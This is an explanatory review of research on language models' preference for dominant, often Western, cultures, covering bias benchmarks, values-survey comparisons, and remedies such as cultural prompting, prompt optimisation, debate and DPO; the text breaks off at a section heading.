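# Reducing language models' preference for dominant cultures: methods and evidence

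## What the preference for dominant cultures is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from a few countries. Their answers lean towards the names, foods, habits and values of those countries, above all the United States and Western Europe, even when a question concerns somewhere else. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, and GPT-4o answered green when the question mentioned Japan.

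So GPT-4o had the Japanese fact but did not produce it. A user who sees only the wrong answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the fact or failed to produce it. The distinction matters because a better prompt can bring out only facts that the model learned in training. Veselovsky and colleagues call the difference between their two results the explicit–implicit localisation gap. It measures how much better a model answers for a culture when the prompt names the culture than when the language of the question is the only clue.

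*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines Western bias as a systematic tendency to fall back on Western values, norms, practices and items, both when a prompt leaves the culture open and when it specifies a non-Western one. The definition covers two different faults. A Western answer to a question about Korea is a mistake, but when a question leaves the culture open, a single Western answer may be acceptable, and the objection is that the model gives everybody the same kind of answer. A model's default is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt indicates which culture is meant.

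The favoured culture need not be Western. When Tan and colleagues asked their questions in Chinese, the answers leaned towards East Asia. The more general term, "dominant culture", means a culture that is heavily represented in a model's training data and that the model defaults to. This is often the culture of the United States, but it can also be that of a leading region within a country.

The preference for dominant cultures takes three forms. These correspond roughly to concepts, knowledge and values, which *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of 127 publications, treats as separate elements of culture.

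- **Items**: names, dishes, drinks, towns, football clubs. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, found models offering alcoholic drinks to complete an Arabic sentence about going out after prayer.
- **Facts and everyday practices**: the pumpkin belongs here, and so does tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north.
- **Values**: whether abortion is ever justifiable, say, or whether more respect for authority would be a good thing. There is no correct answer for the model to miss, only the question of whose answer it resembles.

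A preference for dominant cultures is not quite the same as social stereotyping, though a single model can show both. Naous and colleagues also had models write stories about characters with Arab and Western names, and the word "poor" appeared repeatedly in the stories about Arabs. The usual remedy for a stereotype is to make the group irrelevant, so that changing a character's name does not change their income. Cultural associations, however, should sometimes affect a model's output. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, point out that a model should favour sikhye, a sweet Korean rice drink, over espresso in a sentence about Korean dessert drinks, but has no reason to favour it in a sentence about drinking alone at home. Training a model to treat the two drinks equally in every context would remove associations that people want to keep, so Lee and colleagues train for a preference that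 depends on context.

### What goes on inside a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in a vast quantity of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. In preference tuning, people compare two answers to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred and less likely to produce the kind they rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference tuning that trains the model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model to grade answers.

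Adjusting all of a model's weights takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a large weight matrix, it learns two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. Lee and colleagues use LoRA because it lets a research group retrain a large model on modest hardware.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the token at that point. These lists, called activations, change with the prompt, while the model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Researchers can inspect the activations. They can also shift the model's output without retraining it by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the activations.

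Finally, researchers can ignore what a model writes and look at its probabilities. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. Such products become tiny, so people work with logarithms and add them up:

$$\log P(e \mid c) = \sum_{t} \log P(e_t \mid c, e_{<t})$$

Here *c* is the context, *e* is the phrase and *e*ₜ is its *t*-th token. If a drink's name has two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, the name has a probability of 0.05 and a natural log-probability of about −3.0. In much of this research, saying that a model "prefers" espresso to sikhye means only that espresso scores higher in a given sentence.

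### Items: the Cultural Bias Score

Naous and colleagues turned that comparison into CAMeL, a benchmark, or standard test that others can run. It contains 20,368 Arab and Western items of eight types, taken from Wikidata and web pages and then sorted by native Arabic speakers. It also contains 628 Arabic sentences adapted from Twitter/X posts, each with a blank in place of the item. Of these sentences, 250 are grounded contexts, which point to Arab culture so that only an Arab item fits, and the other 378 are neutral contexts, where an item from any culture fits.

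*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), the successor benchmark, covers nine Asian languages and six cultures, with 19,530 items and 2,173 contexts. Some contexts are culturally grounded, such as "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try ___", and others are neutral, such as "I'm definitely eating ___ today".

Both benchmarks use the Cultural Bias Score (CBS). Take *N* local items *a* and *M* Western items *b* of the same type, put each of them in the blank of a context *c*, and count how often the Western item is the more probable:

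$$\text{CBS}(c) = \frac{100}{N \times M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[P(b_j \mid c) > P(a_i \mid c)\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over many contexts gives the model's score. The example below uses invented probabilities for two Korean drinks and three Western ones, which give six comparisons.

| Western drink | Against sikhye (0.020) | Against sujeonggwa, a cinnamon punch (0.006) |
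|---|---|---|
| Espresso (0.030) | Western wins | Western wins |
| Cola (0.010) | Local wins | Western wins |
| Lemonade (0.008) | Local wins | Western wins |

The Western drink wins four of six comparisons, so the score is 66.7. In a grounded context, a good model should score close to 0. In a neutral context, a score of 50 means no systematic lean either way, and Lee and colleagues use it as their target. The score cannot show whether even-handedness is the right default.

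On CAMeL's grounded contexts, most models scored between 40 and 60, and models trained only on Arabic also did badly. On Camellia, Naous and colleagues expected scores of 0 to 5 but mostly got 30 to 40 from four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download): Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3. The scores were only slightly higher in neutral contexts. This small difference is more informative than the scores themselves, because a model that generally preferred Western words but still responded to the mention of Korea would score much lower in grounded contexts than in neutral ones.

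Word frequency complicates the measurement. Espresso is a more common word than sikhye, so it will tend to be more probable in almost any sentence. Lee and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability that each item has with no context, which leaves what the sentence itself contributes. Their four models still averaged 43 on grounded contexts before any retraining, across ten language settings, so word frequency does not fully explain the preference. Scores also varied widely between languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.0 in Korean, close to the 50 expected by chance, and 12.8 in Vietnamese.

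Scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers compute an item's probability in different ways. CAMeL averages the probabilities of a name's tokens, while Camellia multiplies them. Suppose a local drink has three tokens with probabilities 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8, and a Western drink has one token with a probability of 0.03. Multiplying gives the local drink a score of 0.02, which is below the Western drink's 0.03, but averaging gives it 0.45, which is well above. The two studies also differ in languages and models, so the drop from 40–60 on CAMeL to 30–40 on Camellia is not evidence of progress.

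The score also doesn't describe what a user would see, because it counts wins and ignores margins. If sujeonggwa in the table had beaten cola and lemonade, the score would fall to 33.3, but espresso would still be the most likely of the five drinks. Models that rank Asian items low can still handle them well in other tasks. When Naous and colleagues had the same models pick out an item mentioned in a paragraph, the models were in many cases more accurate for Asian items than for Western ones.

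### Values: distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map

Researchers have no items to rank when they study values, so they compare a model's answers with people's. People's answers usually come from the World Values Survey, which has polled representative national samples on religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of its questions into a map with two axes.

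According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top and reflects how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. Answers to questions about God, national pride, abortion and respect for authority strongly affect a society's position on it. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right and reflects how free people are from obligations to kin in planning their lives. Societies on the left put economic and physical security first and tend to trust strangers less, while those on the right put more weight on individual choice and tolerance. Answers to questions about happiness, trust, homosexuality and signing petitions have the most effect on a society's position on this axis.

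Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed OpenAI's models on this map. They rebuilt it from the answers of 393,536 people, using principal component analysis, a technique that looks for the few combinations of questions along which answers vary most. Each person gets two coordinates, and a country's position is the average over its respondents. Then they put the same ten questions to five GPT models. The prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", with nine other wordings as a check for all but the oldest model, GPT-3. The distance between a model *m* and a country *k* is the ordinary straight-line distance:

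$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_k)^2 + (y_m - y_k)^2}$$

GPT-4o's cultural distance was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, compared with 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. Its average distance from 107 countries and territories was 2.42. All five models were towards the self-expression side, but their positions on the religious axis varied a good deal between versions.

Tao and colleagues list the nearest countries for four models, and the United States is not among the closest three for any of them. On this map, it is one of the more traditional rich countries, with religiosity and national pride well above the Nordic level. "American bias" is therefore a poor name for the preference in values, though it may suit the preference in names and food. A model could default to American first names and still express opinions similar to those common in Finland.

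The two axes capture 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model and a country can be close together on the map and still disagree on particular questions. The coordinates also depend on the data and method used to build the map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilds it from country averages instead of individual answers and keeps only the 88 countries with complete data. Small differences in distance between studies therefore probably mean little.

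A national average also hides disagreement within a country. If half the people choose 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half choose 10, the mean is 5.5, the same as if half had chosen 5 and half 6. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) avoids this by comparing a model's answers with the whole distribution of answers in a country. It covers 101 survey questions, 13 combinations of language and country, and newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

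Tan and colleagues make a more basic objection, that a survey measure assigns every answer to some country's profile and has no place for an answer that favours no culture. In their alternative, several judge models with different cultural personas vote on whether an answer leans towards the West, East Asia, Africa, the Middle East, another region, or nowhere in particular. Including "nowhere" is a clear improvement, but the results vary widely with the judge model. When eight models individually judged GPT-4o's answers to the English questions, the share they called unbiased ranged from 10% with Llama 70B to 99% with GLM4. The vote gave 69%, with ties going to the lowest-numbered label, which was "no bias". The survey map is crude, but it is at least based on what people in each country told interviewers.

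Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's multiple-choice survey answers carry over to the emails and essays people ask it to write.

### Where the preference comes from

The make-up of the training text is a likely cause, and for Arabic there is direct evidence. Naous and colleagues took six collections of Arabic text and trained a simple model on each that only counts which words follow which. Such a model has no leanings beyond those of its text, so its CBS serves as a measure of the collection. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western of the six, followed by international news and web crawls, while local news and tweets scored lowest. A large part of Arabic Wikipedia is about Western subjects, and much of the text on the web is machine translation. Text in a language is therefore often not about the people who speak it, which would explain why models trained only on Arabic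 still favoured Western items. It may also be part of the reason why asking a question in Japanese does so little to make a model assume the question is about Japan.

Later training may strengthen the preference for dominant cultures. Of the models Tao and colleagues compared, GPT-3.5-turbo was the first to be tuned on human feedback, and it gave markedly more secular answers than GPT-3. They suspect that the people who supplied the feedback influenced this shift, but OpenAI has published too little about the training to confirm it or rule it out.

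Some of the bias comes from the languages themselves. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) extended CAMeL to 58,086 items in parallel Arabic and English versions and tested whether models could identify the items in short passages. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B identified 95.6% of Western place names and 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it identified 99.9% and 98.6% of the same places, so the gap nearly vanished.

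One cause is that some words have several meanings. The name of the Arab dish makloube is also the ordinary Arabic word for "flipped", whereas "lasagna" in Arabic letters means only the dish. Arab place names very often double as everyday words. On frequent place names with such a double meaning, even the largest models barely reached 70% accuracy, while most models reached nearly 90% on those without one. Models did poorly both on items that occur fewer than ten times in a large web corpus and on items that occur more than a million times, in the latter case because most of the occurrences have nothing to do with the dish or the town. Collecting more Arabic text would not by itself fix that problem.

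Models also do worse when a name matches a word in another language that uses the same script. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for example, is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens, adds to the problem. Tokenizers give very common strings a token of their own, so a town and an adjective with the same spelling can become the same token. Models did worst on these single-token names, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies were affected most. In Camellia, by contrast, Naous and colleagues found that models did better in a language when their tokenizers covered more of its script. Both findings can hold if a medium-sized vocabulary works best, as Naous and Xu observed for Arabic.

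If this is right, models' failure to recognise Arab entities in text explains part, but only part, of the preference for Western ones that the benchmarks measure. When Naous and Xu computed the CBS in English, where these ambiguities mostly disappear, it fell to between 15 and 30 for names and places. The models struggled with food and drink in both languages.

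## The case for changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is cultural prompting, which means telling the model which culture to answer for. Its supporters point to results like the Japanese pumpkin, which GPT-4o got right once the question mentioned Japan. If models have already learned a good deal about many cultures, naming the culture is enough and they don't need retraining.

Tao and colleagues compare changing the prompt with two alternatives. Further training on local data can work, as with AI Sweden's Swedish version of GPT and the Japanese counterpart to ChatGPT that Japan's government has begun to develop, but few people can afford it. Writing to the model in the local language is free, but Arabic, Spanish and English are each spoken in many countries with different values, and many people who have to write English at work would rather not express American values in it. Adding a sentence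 that names the country works in any language and on closed models, whose weights only the developer can change.

### The test on 107 countries and territories

The main evidence for this view comes from the same experiment that placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. After recording each model's default answers, Tao and colleagues asked it the ten survey questions again, once for every country. Eight of the questions require a single rating or choice. In another, respondents pick their country's two most important aims from a list of four, which includes maintaining order and protecting free speech. In the last, they choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, such as obedience or imagination.

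For Thailand, the instruction began "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". For every model except GPT-3, Tao and colleagues put this sentence in the system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation and that users normally don't see. The survey question followed as the user's message, with an instruction to reply with only a number or a letter. They set the models to give their most probable answer each time and varied the wording as before.

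| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column, which people usually quote, doesn't show the size of the improvement. GPT-3 moved closer to four in five countries, but its average distance fell only slightly. The three later models cut the average distance by more than a third. The drop was much larger for some countries. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan, for example, fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

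With GPT-4o, 29% of countries (about 31 of the 107) saw no improvement or got worse. Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, Andorra's from 0.21 to 2.26, Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48 and Luxembourg's from 0.59 to 2.72. GPT-4o's default answers were already so close to these countries that almost any change would have increased the distance, but that doesn't explain why it increased so much. All four ended up further away than the average country did, so GPT-4o's portrayal of Finns must be quite inaccurate, and its earlier match with Finland was a coincidence. Taiwan's distance also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the default answers weren't close to it.

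A user in Helsinki would therefore have done better not to mention Finland. They could not have known this without survey data to check against.

### Newer models and other questions

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, compared naming the country with changing the language. They used a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which turns 24 questions into scores on six dimensions. The score for individualism, for example, is

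$$\text{IDV} = 35(m_{04} - m_{01}) + 35(m_{09} - m_{06}) + C$$

where *m*₀₄ is the average answer to question 4 and *C* is a constant that centres the scale. A model's distance from a country is the sum of the six absolute differences between their scores. Luther and Brown gave six models the questionnaire in English and in Chinese, with and without a system prompt naming a country, and added up the models' distances from China.

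| Prompt | Total distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country named | 1,349.75 |
| Chinese, no country named | 1,145.25 |
| Chinese, China named | 1,059.00 |
| English, China named | 947.75 |

Naming China in an English prompt reduced the distance by 29.8%, about twice as much as switching to Chinese and more than doing both. This helps people who work in English, but the smallest distance still averages about 26 points per dimension for each model, and Luther and Brown require 20 or less for even a "soft" alignment. No prompt brought GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-V3.1 that close to China. The two DeepSeek models, which a Chinese company makes, stayed closer to the United States under every prompt.

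Luther and Brown's other December 2025 study, *The American Ghost in the Machine*, was broader, testing eight models on China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven of them. The exception, Llama 3.1, moved away from the named country in five of six cases. By country, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan and 17% for China, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to American survey results than to French ones.

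These percentages are less reliable than they look. Luther and Brown trace most of the differences on each dimension to one or two questions, and the formula multiplies small shifts. If the average answer to question 4 moves by one point, the individualism score moves by 35. Still, France fits the same pattern as Finland and Switzerland. Cultural prompting seems to help least with rich Western countries that differ from the model's default in only a few respects.

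A test on more recent models, published in July 2026, points the same way. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares four ways of putting its 101 survey questions to Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One version only translates the question. The others add "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?", in the language of the interview. The score is the reduction in the gap between the model's answer and the distribution of people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

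$$\text{alignment} = d(\text{default answer}, \text{people}) - d(\text{prompted answer}, \text{people})$$

The default answer is what the model says in English with no country named. A negative score means that the prompt made things worse.

| Model | Translation only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How do you think someone…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
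| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

For GPT-5.4, the best wording reduced the gap by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. No wording could have closed it completely, because the test compares the model's single answer with the spread of answers from people who disagree with each other. Gemini's top score also calls for caution, because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the questions in that version.

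Three of the four models did best by a clear margin when asked to predict what somebody else would say. "I am from Jordan" had the smallest effect of the three sentences, but this isn't necessarily a failure, because a user who mentions their nationality and then asks for the model's opinion has not asked it to agree with their compatriots.

The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. By country, results were good for Jordan, Egypt, India and China, but poor for Britain, Canada and the United States with every model. Qwen's predictions for those three were worse than its default answers. The models seem to capture roughly how a religious country differs from a secular one, but not how Canada differs from Britain.

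When asked to predict local answers, models built for a particular language did worse than large general ones. The Arabic model Jais, the Russian YandexGPT and the Hindi model Airavata all scored below GPT-5.4 and Gemini on their home countries. They are also much smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of local training. Still, somebody choosing a model today may do better with a large general one and a good prompt.

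Cultural prompts don't always help. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), national personas brought Qwen and OLMo closer to people's response rates but moved GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek further away. Personas from India and the United States helped slightly on average, while British and South African ones tended to hurt. Layout also mattered, with a bare, direct version of the prompt improving agreement with people by 11.7 points. Formatting may therefore be part of the reason a cultural prompt works in one study and fails in another.

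Even with the better wording, models capture cultural differences only weakly. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to predict how people in 90 societies would rate 150 situations, each an everyday behaviour in a particular setting. The prompt named the society. The models' predictions varied between societies less than half as much as people's ratings did. The models also had trouble predicting which societies were stricter. For the average situation, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was only 0.23 to 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Prompting in the local language helped modestly, but no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria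 and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

All of these tests use ratings or multiple-choice answers, but *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, and two other models scored how individualist the advice was on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding "I am from India" or the equivalent made the advice less individualist in all three models. When the prompt already named the country, switching from English to the local language had no consistent effect. Claude's advice became less individualist, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not change significantly.

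Across all the prompts, with and without a country, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. This comparison is loose because Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to one survey question, and the question matched to arranged marriage is about divorce. By this measure Japan is more individualist than the United States, which is a reason for caution about the exact size of the gap. The result that stating a country changes ordinary advice is more secure, since it does not depend on the survey.

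### Letting software write the prompt

If wording matters this much, there is no reason to settle for the first sentence that a researcher thinks of. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, used DSPy, a programming framework that treats the text of a prompt as something to optimise. They took over Tao and colleagues' map and ten questions and had the software search for the instruction that brought a model closest to real countries. The search works roughly like this:

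1. It starts with an instruction to answer for a given country, placed before the survey questions. The questions themselves never change.
2. A second model, the proposer, writes alternative instructions.
3. The model under test answers the questions for a set of training countries, using each alternative in turn.
4. The software places the answers on the map and measures how far they are from each country's real position.
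5. It keeps the instruction with the smallest average distance and uses the scores to guide the next attempts.

In symbols, it looks for the instruction θ that minimises the average distance *d* of model *m* over the training countries *C*:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} d(m, c; \theta)$$

Eren and colleagues tried two search methods. COPRO rewrites the current best instruction round after round, so it tends to stay near the starting point. MIPROv2 proposes a wider range of instructions, can add worked examples, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to decide which combination to try next. The researchers searched on 80% of the countries and tested the result on the other 20%, repeating this five times so that every country was tested once. The table shows the average distances when a large model, GPT-OSS 120B, proposed the instructions.

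| Model | No country named | Hand-written: "You are a citizen of…" | COPRO | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.36 |

MIPROv2 beat the hand-written sentence on four of the five models, by a wide margin on Llama 4, but did worse on Llama 3.3. COPRO beat the hand-written sentence only on Llama 4. The quality of the proposer also mattered. With Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as the proposer, even MIPROv2 did worse than the hand-written sentence on three of the five models. As with simpler prompts, the gains were mainly for countries far from the default. With MIPROv2, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 closer to Jordan and 0.14 closer to the United States.

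The test used new countries but the same ten questions as the search. An instruction could therefore score well by correcting quirks in how a model answers those questions, such as avoiding the ends of a scale, without improving how accurately it represents life in Jordan. Eren and colleagues warn that a shorter distance on the map does not guarantee appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing or conversation. Unlike a hand-written prompt, the method also needs survey data to optimise against.

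### Drafts, critics and debates

Other researchers leave the model unchanged but have it work in several steps. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) asked five models to write scripts, set in ten countries, in which a reporter interviews local people. OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider. (The benchmark was called CultureLens in the first version of the paper, *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* (2025).) GPT-4o's reporter came across as an outsider in 6.5% of the scripts set in the United States and 72.5% of those set in Papua New Guinea.

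Wan and colleagues first gave GPT-4o passages about the country from Wikipedia or Reddit, but this did not help. They then put fairness guidelines in the prompt, such as avoiding assumptions and asking open questions, and these did help. Finally, they added revision, in three versions. In the simplest, the model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. In the second, one copy of the model acts as critic and another as editor. The third, for which they report results only from GPT-4o, repeats a cycle of criticism, planning and rewriting up to three times.

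The main measure was the gap between the share of outsider scripts for the United States and the average share for the other nine countries. The critic and editor cut this gap by 63% on average, and the repeated cycle cut GPT-4o's gap by 78%. The underlying figures are much less encouraging, because GPT-4o's gap narrowed only because it started writing about the United States as a foreigner would. With the repeated cycle, its share of outsider scripts rose from 0% to 80% for the United States and from about 61% to 93% for the other countries.

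Wan and colleagues count any consistent stance as fair, and a consistently detached reporter may well be better than one who sounds at home only in America. But fewer scripts sounded local than before, which is a drawback for anyone who wanted them to.

Another approach is to have models debate. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of small models, which judged whether characters in short stories covering 75 countries followed their country's etiquette. Each model answered yes, no or neither, commented on the other's answer and then answered again. If the two answers still differed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, chose the final one.

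The small models got 76.3% of the stories right on average when they debated, compared with about 67% when they worked alone. Debate also narrowed the gap between cultures a little. Ki and colleagues measured this gap by dividing accuracy for each group of countries by accuracy for English-speaking countries. The average ratio rose from 0.960 to 0.972, where 1 means equal accuracy.

However, all of these figures come from prompts that already stated the relevant rule of etiquette. Without the rule, the seven small models scored between 43% and 51%. With it, they scored between 64% and 71%, and the ratio between cultures rose from 0.905 to 0.960. The rule therefore improved both the scores and the ratio more than the debate did. Gemma 2 27B, given the rule and no debate, scored 79.2%, which is higher than the average score of the debates it judged. Each debate takes at least six model calls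 per question. Debate makes most sense for people who can run only small models, but even they would gain more from finding the right rule to put in the prompt.

Extra information helped here because judging etiquette requires a fact, which the prompt can supply. It didn't help in the interview scripts because whether a reporter sounds like a local depends on viewpoint, and an encyclopedia article does not change that.

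Tan and colleagues use debate for a different purpose. Their Multi-Agent Cultural Debate is meant to produce answers that favour no culture when the question doesn't specify one. Five copies of a model each receive a detailed persona: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each copy answers the question as that person. In a second round, each reads the other answers and revises its own, looking for common ground and turning local details into general principles. Another call to the model then combines the results. They tested the method with GPT-4o on 100 English questions about food, festivals, manners and daily life, and report the share of unbiased answers in two ways.

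| Evaluation | How it works | GPT-4o alone | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | Eight models judge every answer separately, and their results are averaged | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Vote | Judges with cultural personas vote, and the most common label wins | 69.0% | 86.0% |

Debate comes out ahead on both measures, by 10 points on one and 17 on the other, but its share of unbiased answers is 57.6% when averaged across the judges and 86% when they vote. The judges also disagreed strongly. Debate raised the unbiased share from 60% to 94% according to GPT-4o and from 10% to 11% according to Llama 70B, but lowered it from 30% to 21% according to DeepSeek-R1. In the vote, if two of five judges see no bias and the other three each name a different region, the answer counts as unbiased even though most of the judges objected to it. The 86% therefore depends partly on the counting rule and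 shouldn't be read as the share of answers that users around the world would find neutral.

The improvement is probably real, at least by Tan and colleagues' idea of neutrality. With Qwen-32B as the only judge, the share of answers judged unbiased fell from 80% to 59% without the personas and to 61% without the instruction to seek common ground. But adding a third round of debate also lowered it, to 64%, and they ran each test only once. The instruction to generalise may also explain much of the gain, since an answer with fewer local details contains less that could be judged biased. For someone in Amman who wants to know what to serve at a wedding, such an answer could be worse than a biased one that happens to favour Jordan.

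### Who names the culture?

The main objection to cultural prompting is that people rarely say where they are from. They ask how to turn down an invitation or what to cook for guests, and expect the model to understand. Asking them to add their nationality puts the work on the people the model already serves worst, many of whom will not know it would make a difference.

Luther and Brown reply that the developer can do this for users. A user has to choose the language of each question, but a company can put the country in the system prompt once, for everybody. This is a good answer for a company that knows who its users are, such as a Jordanian bank or a Korean school app. Such a company can also check the results before release, and it should, given what happened with Finland and France.

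A system prompt also applies to every question, including those about other countries. A student in Seoul may want to know about tipping in New York or plan an Italian dinner, and a standing instruction to answer as a Korean could make the answers worse. It is unknown how often this would happen, because the studies of cultural prompting described here score models only on questions where the named country is the right target.

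It is also unclear what the system prompt should say. A company usually knows which country the user is from, but "I am from Jordan" was the weakest of the three country prompts in the July 2026 test. The strongest prompt for most models was a request to predict what Jordanians would say, which suits a survey better than a request for advice. A company whose chatbot has users all over the world does not know even the user's country. It would have to guess from the user's location, language or earlier messages, and a wrong guess in the system prompt could affect every answer that follows.

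## The case for tuning models on local people's preferences

Supporters of preference tuning want to change the model instead of the prompt. They argue that a model gets many of its defaults after pretraining, when annotators compare its answers, and that these annotators come mostly from a few rich Western countries. If that is right, people from each culture should judge the answers relevant to them.

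GPT-3.5-turbo's shift towards secular answers suggests that later training matters. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites work by David Rozado, who found that most chat models lean left on political tests, while the versions without instruction tuning are fairly neutral. Neither result shows that the annotators' nationality caused the change.

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its defaults. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly answered 7 or 8 even when the prompt described a Chinese person. In the World Values Survey, 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1.

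### How DPO learns from a pair of answers

DPO needs a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊, a rejected answer *y*₋ and a frozen copy of the model from before the training, called the reference model. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_+) - \rho(y_-)]\big)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The difference between their logarithms, ρ(*y*), is the answer's log-ratio. It measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since training began. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference, and smaller values allow larger changes. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

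Suppose the question is whether people in China can call older people by their first names. The preferred answer explains that this usually seems disrespectful and suggests "uncle" or "aunt". The rejected answer says that first names are fine, which is the American custom. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

After some training, the local answer is about 7.4 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of +2), and the American answer is about 0.37 times as likely (a log-ratio of −1). With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.55.

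The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −4 would give the same loss, even though the local answer would be less likely than before training. DPO trains the model to rank the local answer higher relative to the other one, which is not quite the same as teaching it to give the local answer.

### What native speakers' judgments add

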